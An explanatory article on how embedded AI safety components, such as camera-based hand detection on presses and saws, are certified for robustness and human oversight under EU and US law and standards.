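# Third-party certification of robustness and human control in AI built into products

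## What does it mean to certify an AI system built into a product?

Engineers and regulators use "certification" to mean a written statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. Such bodies have long certified machines, electrical goods and medical devices. Some of the products they now assess contain artificial intelligence, usually a component that a developer trained on examples rather than programmed rule by rule. An AI component that runs inside a physical product or steers its behavior is called embedded AI. Some certificates for these products include the claims that the AI is robust and that people stay in control of it.

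### A camera that stops a press

An industrial press is a good example because the machine is simple and the harm is obvious. *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021), from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, describes how a moving upper part, the ram, drives a punch down into a die on a fixed bed to cut or shape the metal between them. Workers can be injured when a hand is between the punch and the die. Employers sent OSHA 204 reports of accidents on mechanical power presses from 2007 through 2015, covering 388 injuries. Finger amputations made up 39 percent of the injuries and fingertip amputations another 17 percent. OSHA thinks the true numbers may be higher.

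Many presses therefore have a presence-sensing device, which stops the machine when something enters the danger zone. A common type is the light curtain, a row of beams across the opening that stops the press when anything breaks a beam. Suppose a maker replaces the curtain with a camera and a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted by training on example pictures. The network checks each frame for a hand, and if it detects one, the control system cuts the drive and applies the brake. The camera's advantage is that it could tell a hand from a sheet of metal, while a light curtain reacts the same way to both. This press camera is embedded AI. It is also a safety component, which means a part that protects health or safety, or whose failure would endanger them.

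Robustness is how far a system keeps performing correctly when its inputs or surroundings change, by chance or by attack. The camera may detect bare hands under factory lighting every time and still miss a hand in a grey glove, or any hand once there is oil on the lens. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, watch, overrule or stop the system, and human control is the result when those arrangements work. On the press, the arrangements might include a warning lamp that lights when the camera's view is obscured and a stop button within reach.

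A maker can get one of these right and the other wrong. A press with an excellent stop button may have a camera that misses gloved hands, and the button does little to protect someone whose hand is already under the ram. A press can also have a good camera but no way to stop mid-cycle. OSHA distinguishes part-revolution presses, which have a brake that works mid-cycle, from full-revolution presses, which nobody can stop once the cycle has begun. A flawless camera on a full-revolution press can prevent the next stroke, but neither the camera nor the operator can halt the current one. Evidence that the camera detects hands doesn't show that the press can be stopped, so an assessor has to check both.

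A safety system similar to the press camera is already on sale in a sliding table saw made by the German company Altendorf. The saw uses cameras and AI to detect hands, and drops the blade below the table within a fraction of a second when a hand comes too near. The IFA (2024), the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, examined the system between 2019 and 2022. Its function tests varied skin colour, dirt on the skin, tattoos, lighting and hand position. The saw also runs a check at start-up, and the blade will not turn unless the camera detects both of the operator's hands.

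According to the Altendorf Group (2022), no standard for such a system existed, so the assessor set conditions for this case. The system had to cope with hands moving at up to 2 metres per second, a typical speed for a slip or a reflex. Its controls had to reach a reliability grade that already applied to saws of this type, and its detection of hands had to be adequate. The saw passed. The consumer-testing outlet IMTEST reported in *World First* that the system works with "suitable" gloves. A certificate needs to state the operating conditions, meaning the range of situations in which the product is meant to work, or a buyer cannot know which gloves the assessor had in mind.

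### Who does the assessing

The field takes its vocabulary from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (ISO, 2020). Conformity assessment covers any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The standard sorts these procedures by who carries them out.

If the press maker tests its own camera, that is first-party assessment, and the statement it signs afterwards is a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the maker hires a consultant but controls the consultant's work. If a car company that wants to buy presses sends its own engineers to test the camera, that is second-party assessment. A third party is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user, and only its statement counts as certification. According to ISO, the statement conveys assurance but is not by itself a contractual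 or legal guarantee.

Independence here means that the maker does not control the assessor, though it may pay them. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that legal scholars have criticised the EU's reliance on private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess.

Several activities can feed into a certificate. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as how many milliseconds the ram takes to stop after a hand enters the zone. Inspection examines the thing itself and may rest on professional judgement. An audit gathers information, for example about a company's routines, and compares it with requirements set in advance. Someone then reviews the results, decides whether they suffice, and issues the statement. ISO writes standards for all this work but does not certify anything itself. Its web page *Conformity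 assessment* refers applicants to outside certification bodies.

Assessors need assessing too. Accreditation, in EU law, is a formal finding by a national accreditation body that an assessor meets the standards for a specific activity. Each EU country has a single such body, which acts as a non-profit public authority. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German one, list the standards that matter most for AI, all from the ISO/IEC 17000 family:

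- 17065 for bodies that certify products, processes and services
- 17021-1 for bodies that audit and certify management systems
- 17025 for testing and calibration laboratories
- 17020 for inspection bodies

The words "specific activity" matter. A firm with accreditation to audit management systems has not shown that it can test a camera.

A notified body is an assessor that an EU country designates to carry out checks required by EU product law, including the AI Act. Accreditation is the preferred way for it to prove its competence. The United States has a rough counterpart in OSHA's recognition of private laboratories that test and certify products. In October 2026 OSHA extended one company's recognition to a site in Norway, after staff visited, found shortcomings and accepted the company's corrections. *OSHA Recognizes Norway Site for Product Safety Testing and Certification* (2026), in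 the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, reported OSHA's reminder that recognition gives a laboratory no government authority.

Requiring third-party certification does not guarantee that anyone will offer it. In 1988 OSHA began to allow presses that start their own stroke when a sensor detects that the danger zone is clear, but only if an approved third party validated each installation and returned at least once a year. OSHA expected testing laboratories and industry groups to do this work, but by 2021 none had applied. An Ohio company, Interlake Stamping, had used such a system under an experimental exemption since 1976 and recorded no injuries with it in 26 years. It sought permanent relief from the third-party rule, gave up because of the cost of OSHA's alternative conditions, and removed the system in 2013. OSHA knows of no other plant that uses one.

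### What the certificate is about

A certificate may cover an organisation's management system, a process or a product, but certificates for these can look much alike on a company's website.

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs some part of its work. The most familiar certifications are for management systems under ISO 9001 and the environmental standard ISO 14001, according to *What is certification?* (2021) from IAF, a former international association of accreditation bodies. The equivalent standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify against it. If the press maker holds a 42001 certificate, an auditor has found that the company manages its AI work in an orderly way, for example by assessing risks and giving named people responsibility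 for them. The certificate does not establish whether this camera sees a gloved hand, because the company could identify gloves as a risk, document it properly, judge it acceptable and ship the camera.

A certificate for a development process is more closely tied to the product. It might cover how the maker collects training pictures, who approves a change to the network and which tests a new version must pass before release. A buyer could learn from it that the maker's procedure includes tests with gloves, but not how this camera did in them or whether they resembled the work in the buyer's own plant. A sound procedure also does not guarantee a sound network, since two training runs with the same recipe can produce networks that make mistakes on different pictures.

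Product certification assesses the product itself. UL 3115, a set of requirements from the American certifier UL Solutions, covers AI in products. For the table saw, the accident insurer for the German wood and metal trades certified the whole machine, pairing the camera system with one model of saw. This is the most informative kind of certificate for someone who works at the machine, but also the narrowest. The same camera on a press with a slower brake is a different product, and the IFA notes that the saw system would need adapting before use elsewhere. A product certificate for the press camera would not cover gloves outside the stated operating conditions, or a bracket that someone knocks out of line a year later.

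Certifiers of AI products do not yet have a common template. Luxembourg's standards office, in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), lists ISO/IEC 42007 as still under development in July 2026. The standard is meant to give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems.

### Functional safety and its failure rates

Much of what an assessor asks about a machine's safety component comes from functional safety, the engineering discipline of keeping the risk from malfunctioning control systems below a set level. The general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 62061 adapts it to machines.

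The work begins with a safety function, such as "when a hand enters the danger zone, stop the ram before it reaches the hand". If the press keeps moving when it should stop, engineers call the failure dangerous. They count these failures rather than needless stops, which interrupt production but hurt nobody. Safety integrity levels, or SILs, set bands for how often dangerous failures may happen. According to the IFA (2017), if a function is needed at most once a year, engineers estimate the chance that it fails when needed. For functions needed more often, which covers nearly all machinery, they estimate dangerous failures per hour. The permitted bands come from Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a page from a manufacturer of safety controls, and the last column adds a conversion into years of non-stop running.

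| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (about 11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (about 114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (about 1,140 years) |

A fourth level exists in the general standard, but according to the IFA machinery has no use for it.

Engineers cannot test a press for 1,140 years, so they calculate the figure from the known failure rates of relays, valves and chips. They also consider the design, such as whether a second channel can still stop the machine when the first fails, and how quickly the control system detects its own faults. A parallel standard, EN ISO 13849-1, grades controls by performance levels that run up to e. The saw camera had to reach level c. The IFA's worked examples include an electrohydraulic press control at level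 e, so a camera guarding a press might well have to reach a higher level than the saw camera.

### Why a trained network fits these rules badly

The rates in the table cover random hardware failures, such as a valve sticking or a chip burning out. Ordinary software does not wear out, so engineers guard against mistakes in code by following a set method. They write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and review and test that code.

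Neither approach works well for a neural network. When the press camera misses a grey glove, nothing has broken. The chip has correctly computed the result from the trained numbers, and it will miss the glove again if given the same picture. A second computer running the same network protects against a burnt-out chip, but it will miss the glove too. Code review does not help much either, because no line of code defines what a hand looks like. The network learned that from training pictures, and if few of them showed grey gloves, a reviewer cannot see the gap by reading the code.

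Suppose, for illustration, that a hand strays under the moving ram once an hour and the network misses one hand in a thousand. That makes one dangerous failure per thousand hours, a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 1, even if the hardware works perfectly. The miss rate would also hold only for the mix of hands, gloves and lighting used in the test, so gloves from a new supplier could change it.

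ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of specifications on functional safety and AI, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. The IFA had to assess the table saw's camera without it. It certified the camera as an assistance system but refused to class it as a protective device. That would have required proof that the system recognises all hands in every work situation, which the IFA considers impossible where machine learning is involved. The ordinary blade guard therefore has to stay on the saw. When Altendorf announced the certification, it predicted that accidents on these saws "can be almost completely prevented". That may turn out to be right, but it goes beyond what the IFA certified.

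## When does the law require an outside check?

For most industrial products sold in the European Union, two laws determine whether an outside check is required. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems of every kind. The Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, covers machines and their safety components. In July 2026 the EU changed how the two laws interact, which affects the press camera among other products.

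### What Articles 14 and 15 demand

Two of the AI Act's requirements correspond to the claims of human control and robustness on certificates. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, and stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. They must also be able to interpret the output, overrule it, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. All of this applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the measures into the product or specify them for the buyer to set up.

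Article 15 requires the system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and by what measure. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults inside it or in its surroundings. It must also resist attackers who tamper with the training data or craft inputs that cause the network to make mistakes.

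Neither article specifies how many hands a press camera may miss, which gloves it has to recognise or how quickly an operator must be able to stop the ram. The wording is loose partly because the same articles also apply to very different products, such as software that ranks job applicants. Legislators left the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Without such standards, two assessors could both read Article 15 correctly and still disagree about whether one missed hand in ten thousand is appropriate.

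### Who checks under Article 43

Under Article 43, who verifies compliance with these requirements depends on why a system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as biometric identification, hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices.

For most of the uses in Annex III, providers check their own compliance, and no outsider takes part. Under this procedure, which Annex VI calls internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and compares the AI system's technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk AI. It also confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the AI system after sale match that documentation. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the provider has to assess its quality management system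 only once.

Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the provider's quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and can ask for further tests or run them itself. Afterwards it keeps checking that the provider follows the approved quality system. Legislators designed this procedure for AI, but it is compulsory in full only for biometric systems whose provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. A biometric provider that has fully applied either may choose internal control instead.

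AI in physical products is handled differently. Annex I has two parts, and for products under the laws in Section A, the provider follows the procedure in the product law and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. The Commission wanted to spare makers two separate assessments of one product. Most of the product laws take their procedures from a common EU set of modules, each with a letter. These are the ones that matter most here:

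| Module | What happens | Outside audit of the maker's quality system |
|---|---|---|
| A | The maker checks its own design and production | No |
| B with C | A notified body examines the design of a product type, and the maker ensures that later units match it | No |
| B with F | A notified body examines the type and then verifies the products made to it | No |
| G | A notified body checks an individual unit | No |
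| H | A notified body approves the maker's quality system and keeps it under surveillance | Yes |
| H1 | As in H, but the notified body also examines the design | Yes |

### How AI in a product becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product law already requires a third-party assessment of that product. If the product law does not require one, Articles 14 and 15 do not apply to the AI, however important the AI is.

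Custom-made software that guides a patient's treatment can belong to the highest risk class in EU medical device law, because a mistake could kill. But that law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, so the AI in them is not high-risk under the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this and want it corrected urgently. The July 2026 amendment left the two conditions in place.

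The rule is less clear when a product law requires a third party only if the maker has not followed harmonised standards, as with toys, some boats and some machines. Read literally, Article 6(1) would exclude the AI in these products from the high-risk category, since the maker can always avoid the third party by following the standards. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because Article 43 lets these makers skip the third party only if they also apply harmonised standards covering the AI requirements. That condition would be pointless if their AI could never be high-risk. The 2026 amendment rests on the same assumption, since it confirms that makers of products with high-risk AI may keep using an option to skip the third party. High-risk AI can therefore reach the market without an outside check.

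### What the product procedures leave out

Jacobs and colleagues worked out which procedures each category of product could use under the Section A laws, which then still included machinery. Every module from A to H was available for at least one category. Module H1, which Annex VII largely copies, was available only for lifts and cableways. Many products could instead use modules B, C, F or G, none of which requires an audit or later surveillance of the maker's quality system.

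They think this matters more for AI than for ordinary products. If an assessor cannot predict a network's behaviour by examining it, a single examination gives little assurance, and a system that keeps learning may get worse after the assessment. The assessor then needs to know whether the maker notices problems and how it responds, which requires observing the organisation over time. Most of the product laws predate the AI Act, and legislators chose their procedures with other hazards in mind, such as defects in physical production.

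The same criticism applies to the rule on what counts as high-risk. Product laws require a third-party check for dangerous products, and the AI Act relies on that judgement, with no test of whether AI has made the product more dangerous. A machine that was safe enough for its maker to check alone may need an outside check once a neural network controls when it moves.

The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in use. A press camera with a fixed network will not change in use, although the factory around it can. Examining one specimen would not show whether the maker collects and acts on reports of hands the camera missed.

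Part of this criticism is now out of date. Under the amended Article 43, the assessment of a high-risk system in a Section A product must include the quality management system, and Annex VII's rules on later surveillance also apply. Jacobs and colleagues anticipated this change from the Commission's proposal, which would also have deleted the rules on examining the technical documentation and testing the AI. They warned that an assessor could approve the organisation without assessing the AI. The final text requires an assessment of both, but it is less clear about who audits the quality management system when a maker lawfully uses no notified body.

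### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Members of the European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, a year later than the original date for products. The Commission had proposed to start the transition period only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*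 (2026), a law firm's summary, describes each institution's position in the negotiations.

A product that reaches the market before the new requirements apply to it doesn't have to meet them for as long as its design stays unchanged. For example, a maker that lawfully sells one unit of a lift with high-risk AI in July 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards under this exemption.

The Omnibus also clarified and narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The press camera qualifies under either test, but a second camera that checks finished parts for scratches would not. Software that adjusts the speed of the ram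 to save electricity counts if a malfunction could injure someone.

The most important change for the press moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A, according to Cuatrecasas, but the final text moved only machinery. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the laws still in Section A already protect people at least as well as the AI Act. It can then limit the AI Act's matching requirements, including Articles 14 and 15, for products under those laws.

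Supporters made two main arguments. The first was that the standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to run the system. This is a strong argument for delay, because a maker can hardly show that its camera has an "appropriate" level of robustness when nobody has settled what that means. The second was that machine makers would have had to comply with two overlapping laws. About 98 percent of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the preamble to the Machinery Regulation, so duplicated paperwork could be a burden. But the evidence of overlap is weaker. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them", but a few paragraphs later gives possible overlaps as a reason for moving machinery.

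However, the delay gives makers another year to sell products that need not meet Articles 14 and 15, and the exemption for unchanged designs could keep some of those products on sale much longer. The decision to move machinery also makes its AI requirements depend on rules that the Commission has yet to write. Those rules must give a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, but people could disagree about whether a particular rule does. Jacobs and colleagues objected that the legislators behind the original Act seemed to care more about sparing makers extra procedures than about dealing with the risks specific to AI, and this broader objection applies here too.

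### The press camera under machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, the date before a correction, as the compliance company IBF Solutions notes. Until the regulation applies, the Machinery Directive of 2006 governs presses. Type-examination certificates issued under the directive remain valid until they expire. The European Union replaced the directive partly because it had gaps on AI and other digital technologies, according to the regulation's preamble.

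Annex I of the Machinery Regulation contains two lists of higher-risk products. The maker of a Part A product must go to a notified body and can choose between module B with C, module G and module H. The maker of a Part B product may check its own product under module A only if it has followed harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant safety requirements. Makers of machinery on neither list always check it themselves.

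Part A includes safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes machines with such a system built in, but the compulsory check then covers only that system. Part B includes devices that detect the presence of people, and presses for cold metalworking that a worker loads or unloads by hand, if their moving parts can travel more than 6 millimetres and faster than 30 millimetres per second.

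Whether the press camera belongs in Part A therefore depends on what "self-evolving" means, and the regulation does not define it. A narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning after sale, while a broad one also includes networks that learned during development and then stayed fixed. Intertek (2025) prefers a broader reading based on a system's capabilities and not only on when it learns. Intertek is a certification company and would gain business if more products needed a notified body, though it acknowledges that most machine learning systems are fixed once in use.

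The wording of the regulation seems to favour the narrow reading. The preamble describes machines that can learn to perform new actions. The safety requirements require makers to assess hazards that may arise later from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, and they restrict changes to settings during a machine's "learning phase". None of this fits a camera whose network never changes after it leaves the factory. The question is still open, however. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. The first four chapters, approved that month, cover cybersecurity, seating and restraints, vibrations and overhead power lines.

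The dispute may not matter much at first for the press camera. If the network is fixed and the camera falls under Part B, the maker can avoid a notified body only by following standards that cover such a camera. No standard covered Altendorf's table saw when the IFA assessed it. As long as none covers press cameras like this one, the maker needs a notified body under either reading. Once a suitable standard exists, the narrow reading would let the maker check the camera without a notified body.

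The choice of reading matters more for machines outside both lists. Suppose a manufacturer builds a camera with a fixed network into a conveyor to stop the belt when it detects a hand. On the narrow reading, no third party has to assess the conveyor, so the AI is not high-risk. The requirements that the Commission has to add by August 2028 will therefore not apply to it.

The safety rules that apply to all machinery from January 2027 already cover robustness, and some are worded more absolutely than Article 15. Errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and where the risks warrant it, the system must withstand foreseeable attacks. Taken literally, the rule on errors would exclude any camera that uses a neural network, because all such cameras sometimes miss a hand. But where the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the regulation requires the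 maker only to come as close to it as possible. Machines that are self-evolving and designed to work with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and space, keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year, and allow people to correct them at any time.

Under the AI Act as first adopted, the press camera would also have had to meet Articles 14 and 15 from August 2027, and the notified body would have checked them together with the machinery requirements. Now it will have to meet whatever equivalents the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation, by August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI are available, makers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they comply.

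The Omnibus did not change the modules for machinery, so machinery again has the problem that the new Article 43 solved for other products. A press maker that chooses module B with C has its camera examined but not its quality system. Under module H, the notified body approves the quality system, but Jacobs and colleagues read the module as not requiring anyone to test or inspect the AI itself. The Commission's new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, so makers will need a suitable quality system, but they may still be able to choose a module in which no outsider audits it.

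### Vehicles and aircraft

Vehicles and aircraft have been in Section B since the AI Act was first adopted, and the Machinery Regulation largely excludes them too. National authorities approve vehicle types before sale, and the EU's aviation safety agency certifies aircraft designs. But these bodies apply their own sectors' rules, and no procedure yet requires them to check a driver-assistance system against Articles 14 and 15. The EU intends to add corresponding requirements through later rules under the vehicle and aviation laws.

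The Commission must adopt AI requirements for machinery, and they must apply by a fixed date. For aviation, the Omnibus says only that the AI Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission makes rules on AI safety components, and it sets no deadline. Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable for vehicles either. Meanwhile, member states may allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products if they first adopt a framework of safeguards and notify the Commission.

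### Penalties and recalls

The move to Section B also affects the penalties a maker risks by breaking the rules. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a provider that neglects its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For supplying misleading information to a notified body, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, again whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower amount is the limit. Notified bodies can also be fined.

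These fines do not apply to AI that the Act covers only through Section B. For machinery, each member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and may include criminal penalties for serious breaches. The consequences of selling an unsafe press camera could therefore vary considerably between countries.

National market surveillance authorities can also act after a product has gone on sale. If they have reason to think a press camera is dangerous, they must evaluate it. If it breaks the rules, they require the maker to fix the problem. If the maker does not do so in time, the authorities can restrict the camera's sale, withdraw it from the market or order a recall. They inform the Commission and the other member states, and the measure counts as justified if nobody objects within three months.

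If a camera turns out to be dangerous even though it meets every requirement, authorities must require the maker to remove the risk, withdraw the camera or recall it. The maker uses the CE marking to declare that its product complies with EU law. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking, so buyers can see that it was involved. Neither the marking nor the number protects the maker from a claim for damages if the camera fails to detect a hand.

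## How does a standard differ from a law?

A law binds everyone within its scope. A standard is a set of agreed requirements or methods, and following it is voluntary unless a law, contract or court gives it force. A certificate for the press camera could refer to a law, a standard or criteria that the certifier wrote itself.

| | Certifier's own criteria | International standard | Harmonised standard | Regulation |
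|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UL 3115 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286, on quality management for AI | The AI Act |
| Who writes it | The certifier | Experts from national standards bodies, in ISO and IEC committees | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Who must follow it | Makers that want this certificate | Nobody, unless a contract or a law requires it | Nobody, since a maker may show in another way that it meets the law | Everyone it covers |
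| Who checks | The certifier | The maker, a customer or a certification body | The maker, or a notified body where the law requires one | Public authorities, and notified bodies where the law requires them |
| What follows from failure | No certificate, or loss of it | No certificate, and breach of contract if a contract required the standard | No presumption of conformity, so the maker needs other evidence | Fines, sales bans or recalls |
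| Free to read? | The certifier decides | Usually not | Only after citation in the Official Journal | Yes |

A certifier can write its own criteria quickly, and sometimes it has to, as with Altendorf's saw. But a commercial certifier that does so decides how hard the test is, and the companies that take the test pay its fees. International standards take longer to write, but they spread that decision across many countries. By July 2026, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité.

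### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

The EU has relied on harmonised standards since 1985. Three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write them. In February 2026, the European Commission described how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. It sent one for AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act was law, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. On its Q&A page about the standards, the Commission lists ten subjects, including human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

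JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote, to explain the law and point out problems, but they don't draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft that existed and found fault with the level of technical detail, the scope and the way the drafts fitted together.

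A finished draft then goes to public enquiry. Anyone interested can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote. To pass, a draft needs the support of enough national bodies, representing enough of the population. Normally the committee then revises the draft, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.

At this point anyone can buy the standard, but following it has no special effect under the AI Act. The Commission still has to assess whether it adequately covers the law's requirements. The Commission's checklist requires wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that other people can reproduce. A clause demanding "adequate" detection of gloved hands would presumably fail, while one that specified the gloves, the lighting and the number of trials might pass.

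If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Authorities must then treat a system that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. This is called the presumption of conformity. Without it, the press maker would have to build its own case that its camera is robust enough, and the authority might not accept it.

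The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. If a robustness standard covered dirt and poor lighting but not deliberate attacks, a maker that followed it would still need separate evidence about attacks. The European Parliament or a member state can also object that a cited standard does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

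Harmonised standards are formally voluntary. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote that following them "can be the only way" for companies to show compliance in practice. A small press maker is unlikely to have the staff to invent its own measure of robustness and defend it before an authority, so it may have little choice but to follow the standard.

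### Common specifications as the fallback

If the standards are not delivered or are inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself. A system that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. They are harder to ignore than a standard, because a provider of high-risk AI that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

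In February 2026 the European Commission was worried about delays at JTC 21 but had no plans to write common specifications. It preferred to keep supporting the committee, whose documents reflect a consensus of industry and society. It was also considering interim guidance, which could help the press maker decide what to test but would not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission promised to reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

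The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, thinks JTC 21's standards deal mainly with procedures and documentation. It wants the Commission to consider common specifications for safety and rights concerns that the harmonised standards do not capture. It also suggests that a proposed benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately.

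### Where the AI standards stand

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is furthest along. Its public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. The draft failed because too few national bodies supported it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee worked through the comments, and a second vote closed on 11 June. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gave 4 August as the publication date, although Portail Qualité already listed it as published in July.

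EN 18286 did not gain legal effect when it was published. The Official Journal had cited no standard for the AI Act by February 2026, and the catalogue entry for EN 18286 still read "Not Harmonized" in June. The Commission planned to begin its formal review only after publication.

Companies could easily confuse EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001, which also covers how an organisation manages AI. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement of a quality management system, partly because the standard and the Act define risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include profit. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A missed glove is a risk under both definitions, but a company focused on its own objectives might reasonably worry more about a late delivery.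 CEN and CENELEC have nevertheless moved to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. It could then carry an EN number, as harmonised standards do, without giving a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The standards closest to Articles 14 and 15 belong to a series called prEN 18229, in which "pr" marks a draft. In February 2026 it had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since split it into five:

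- Part 1, logging
- Part 2, transparency
- Part 3, human oversight
- Part 4, accuracy
- Part 5, robustness

In July, Portail Qualité still listed the first three as in development. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both the accuracy project and the robustness project, on two separate pages titled *AI trustworthiness framework*. But the committee had already revised a combined draft on accuracy and robustness in the winter and was about to send it to the Commission, so the August projects probably continue that work under new numbers.

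CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures from October 2025, intended to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. Comments from that enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. For example, if a trade union pointed out that a draft robustness standard had no test for gloved hands, the committee could publish the standard without one. EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so it could not skip the vote.

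EN 18286 took about ten months to go from enquiry draft to planned publication. If the robustness standard had gone to enquiry in August 2026 and kept the same pace, it would appear around mid-2027, and the Commission would still have to review it. That could be early enough for AI in products, whose requirements apply later. But the first of these standards to be finished covers how a press maker should organise its company, and those on testing the camera are still drafts.

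### How voluntary standards become binding in the United States

In the United States, a standard can gain force in several ways even if no government requested it. The most direct is for an agency to copy a private standard into its own rules. OSHA based its rule for mechanical power presses on a 1971 industry standard, ANSI B11.1, and employers who had been free to ignore the standard then had to obey the rule. The industry has since revised the standard several times, but OSHA's rule is still based largely on the 1971 version, so a press can comply with the law without meeting the current standard.

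Building codes can also make a standard binding. Private organisations publish model codes that refer to product standards, and states and cities turn these codes into law, often with local changes. One widely used code for houses requires smoke alarms "listed" to the standard UL 217, meaning that an approved certifier has tested the product and put it on a public list. Where that code applies, a builder may not install an unlisted alarm, even though legislators did not write UL 217. If a model code required UL 3115 for building controls that contain AI, that standard could become binding in the same way.

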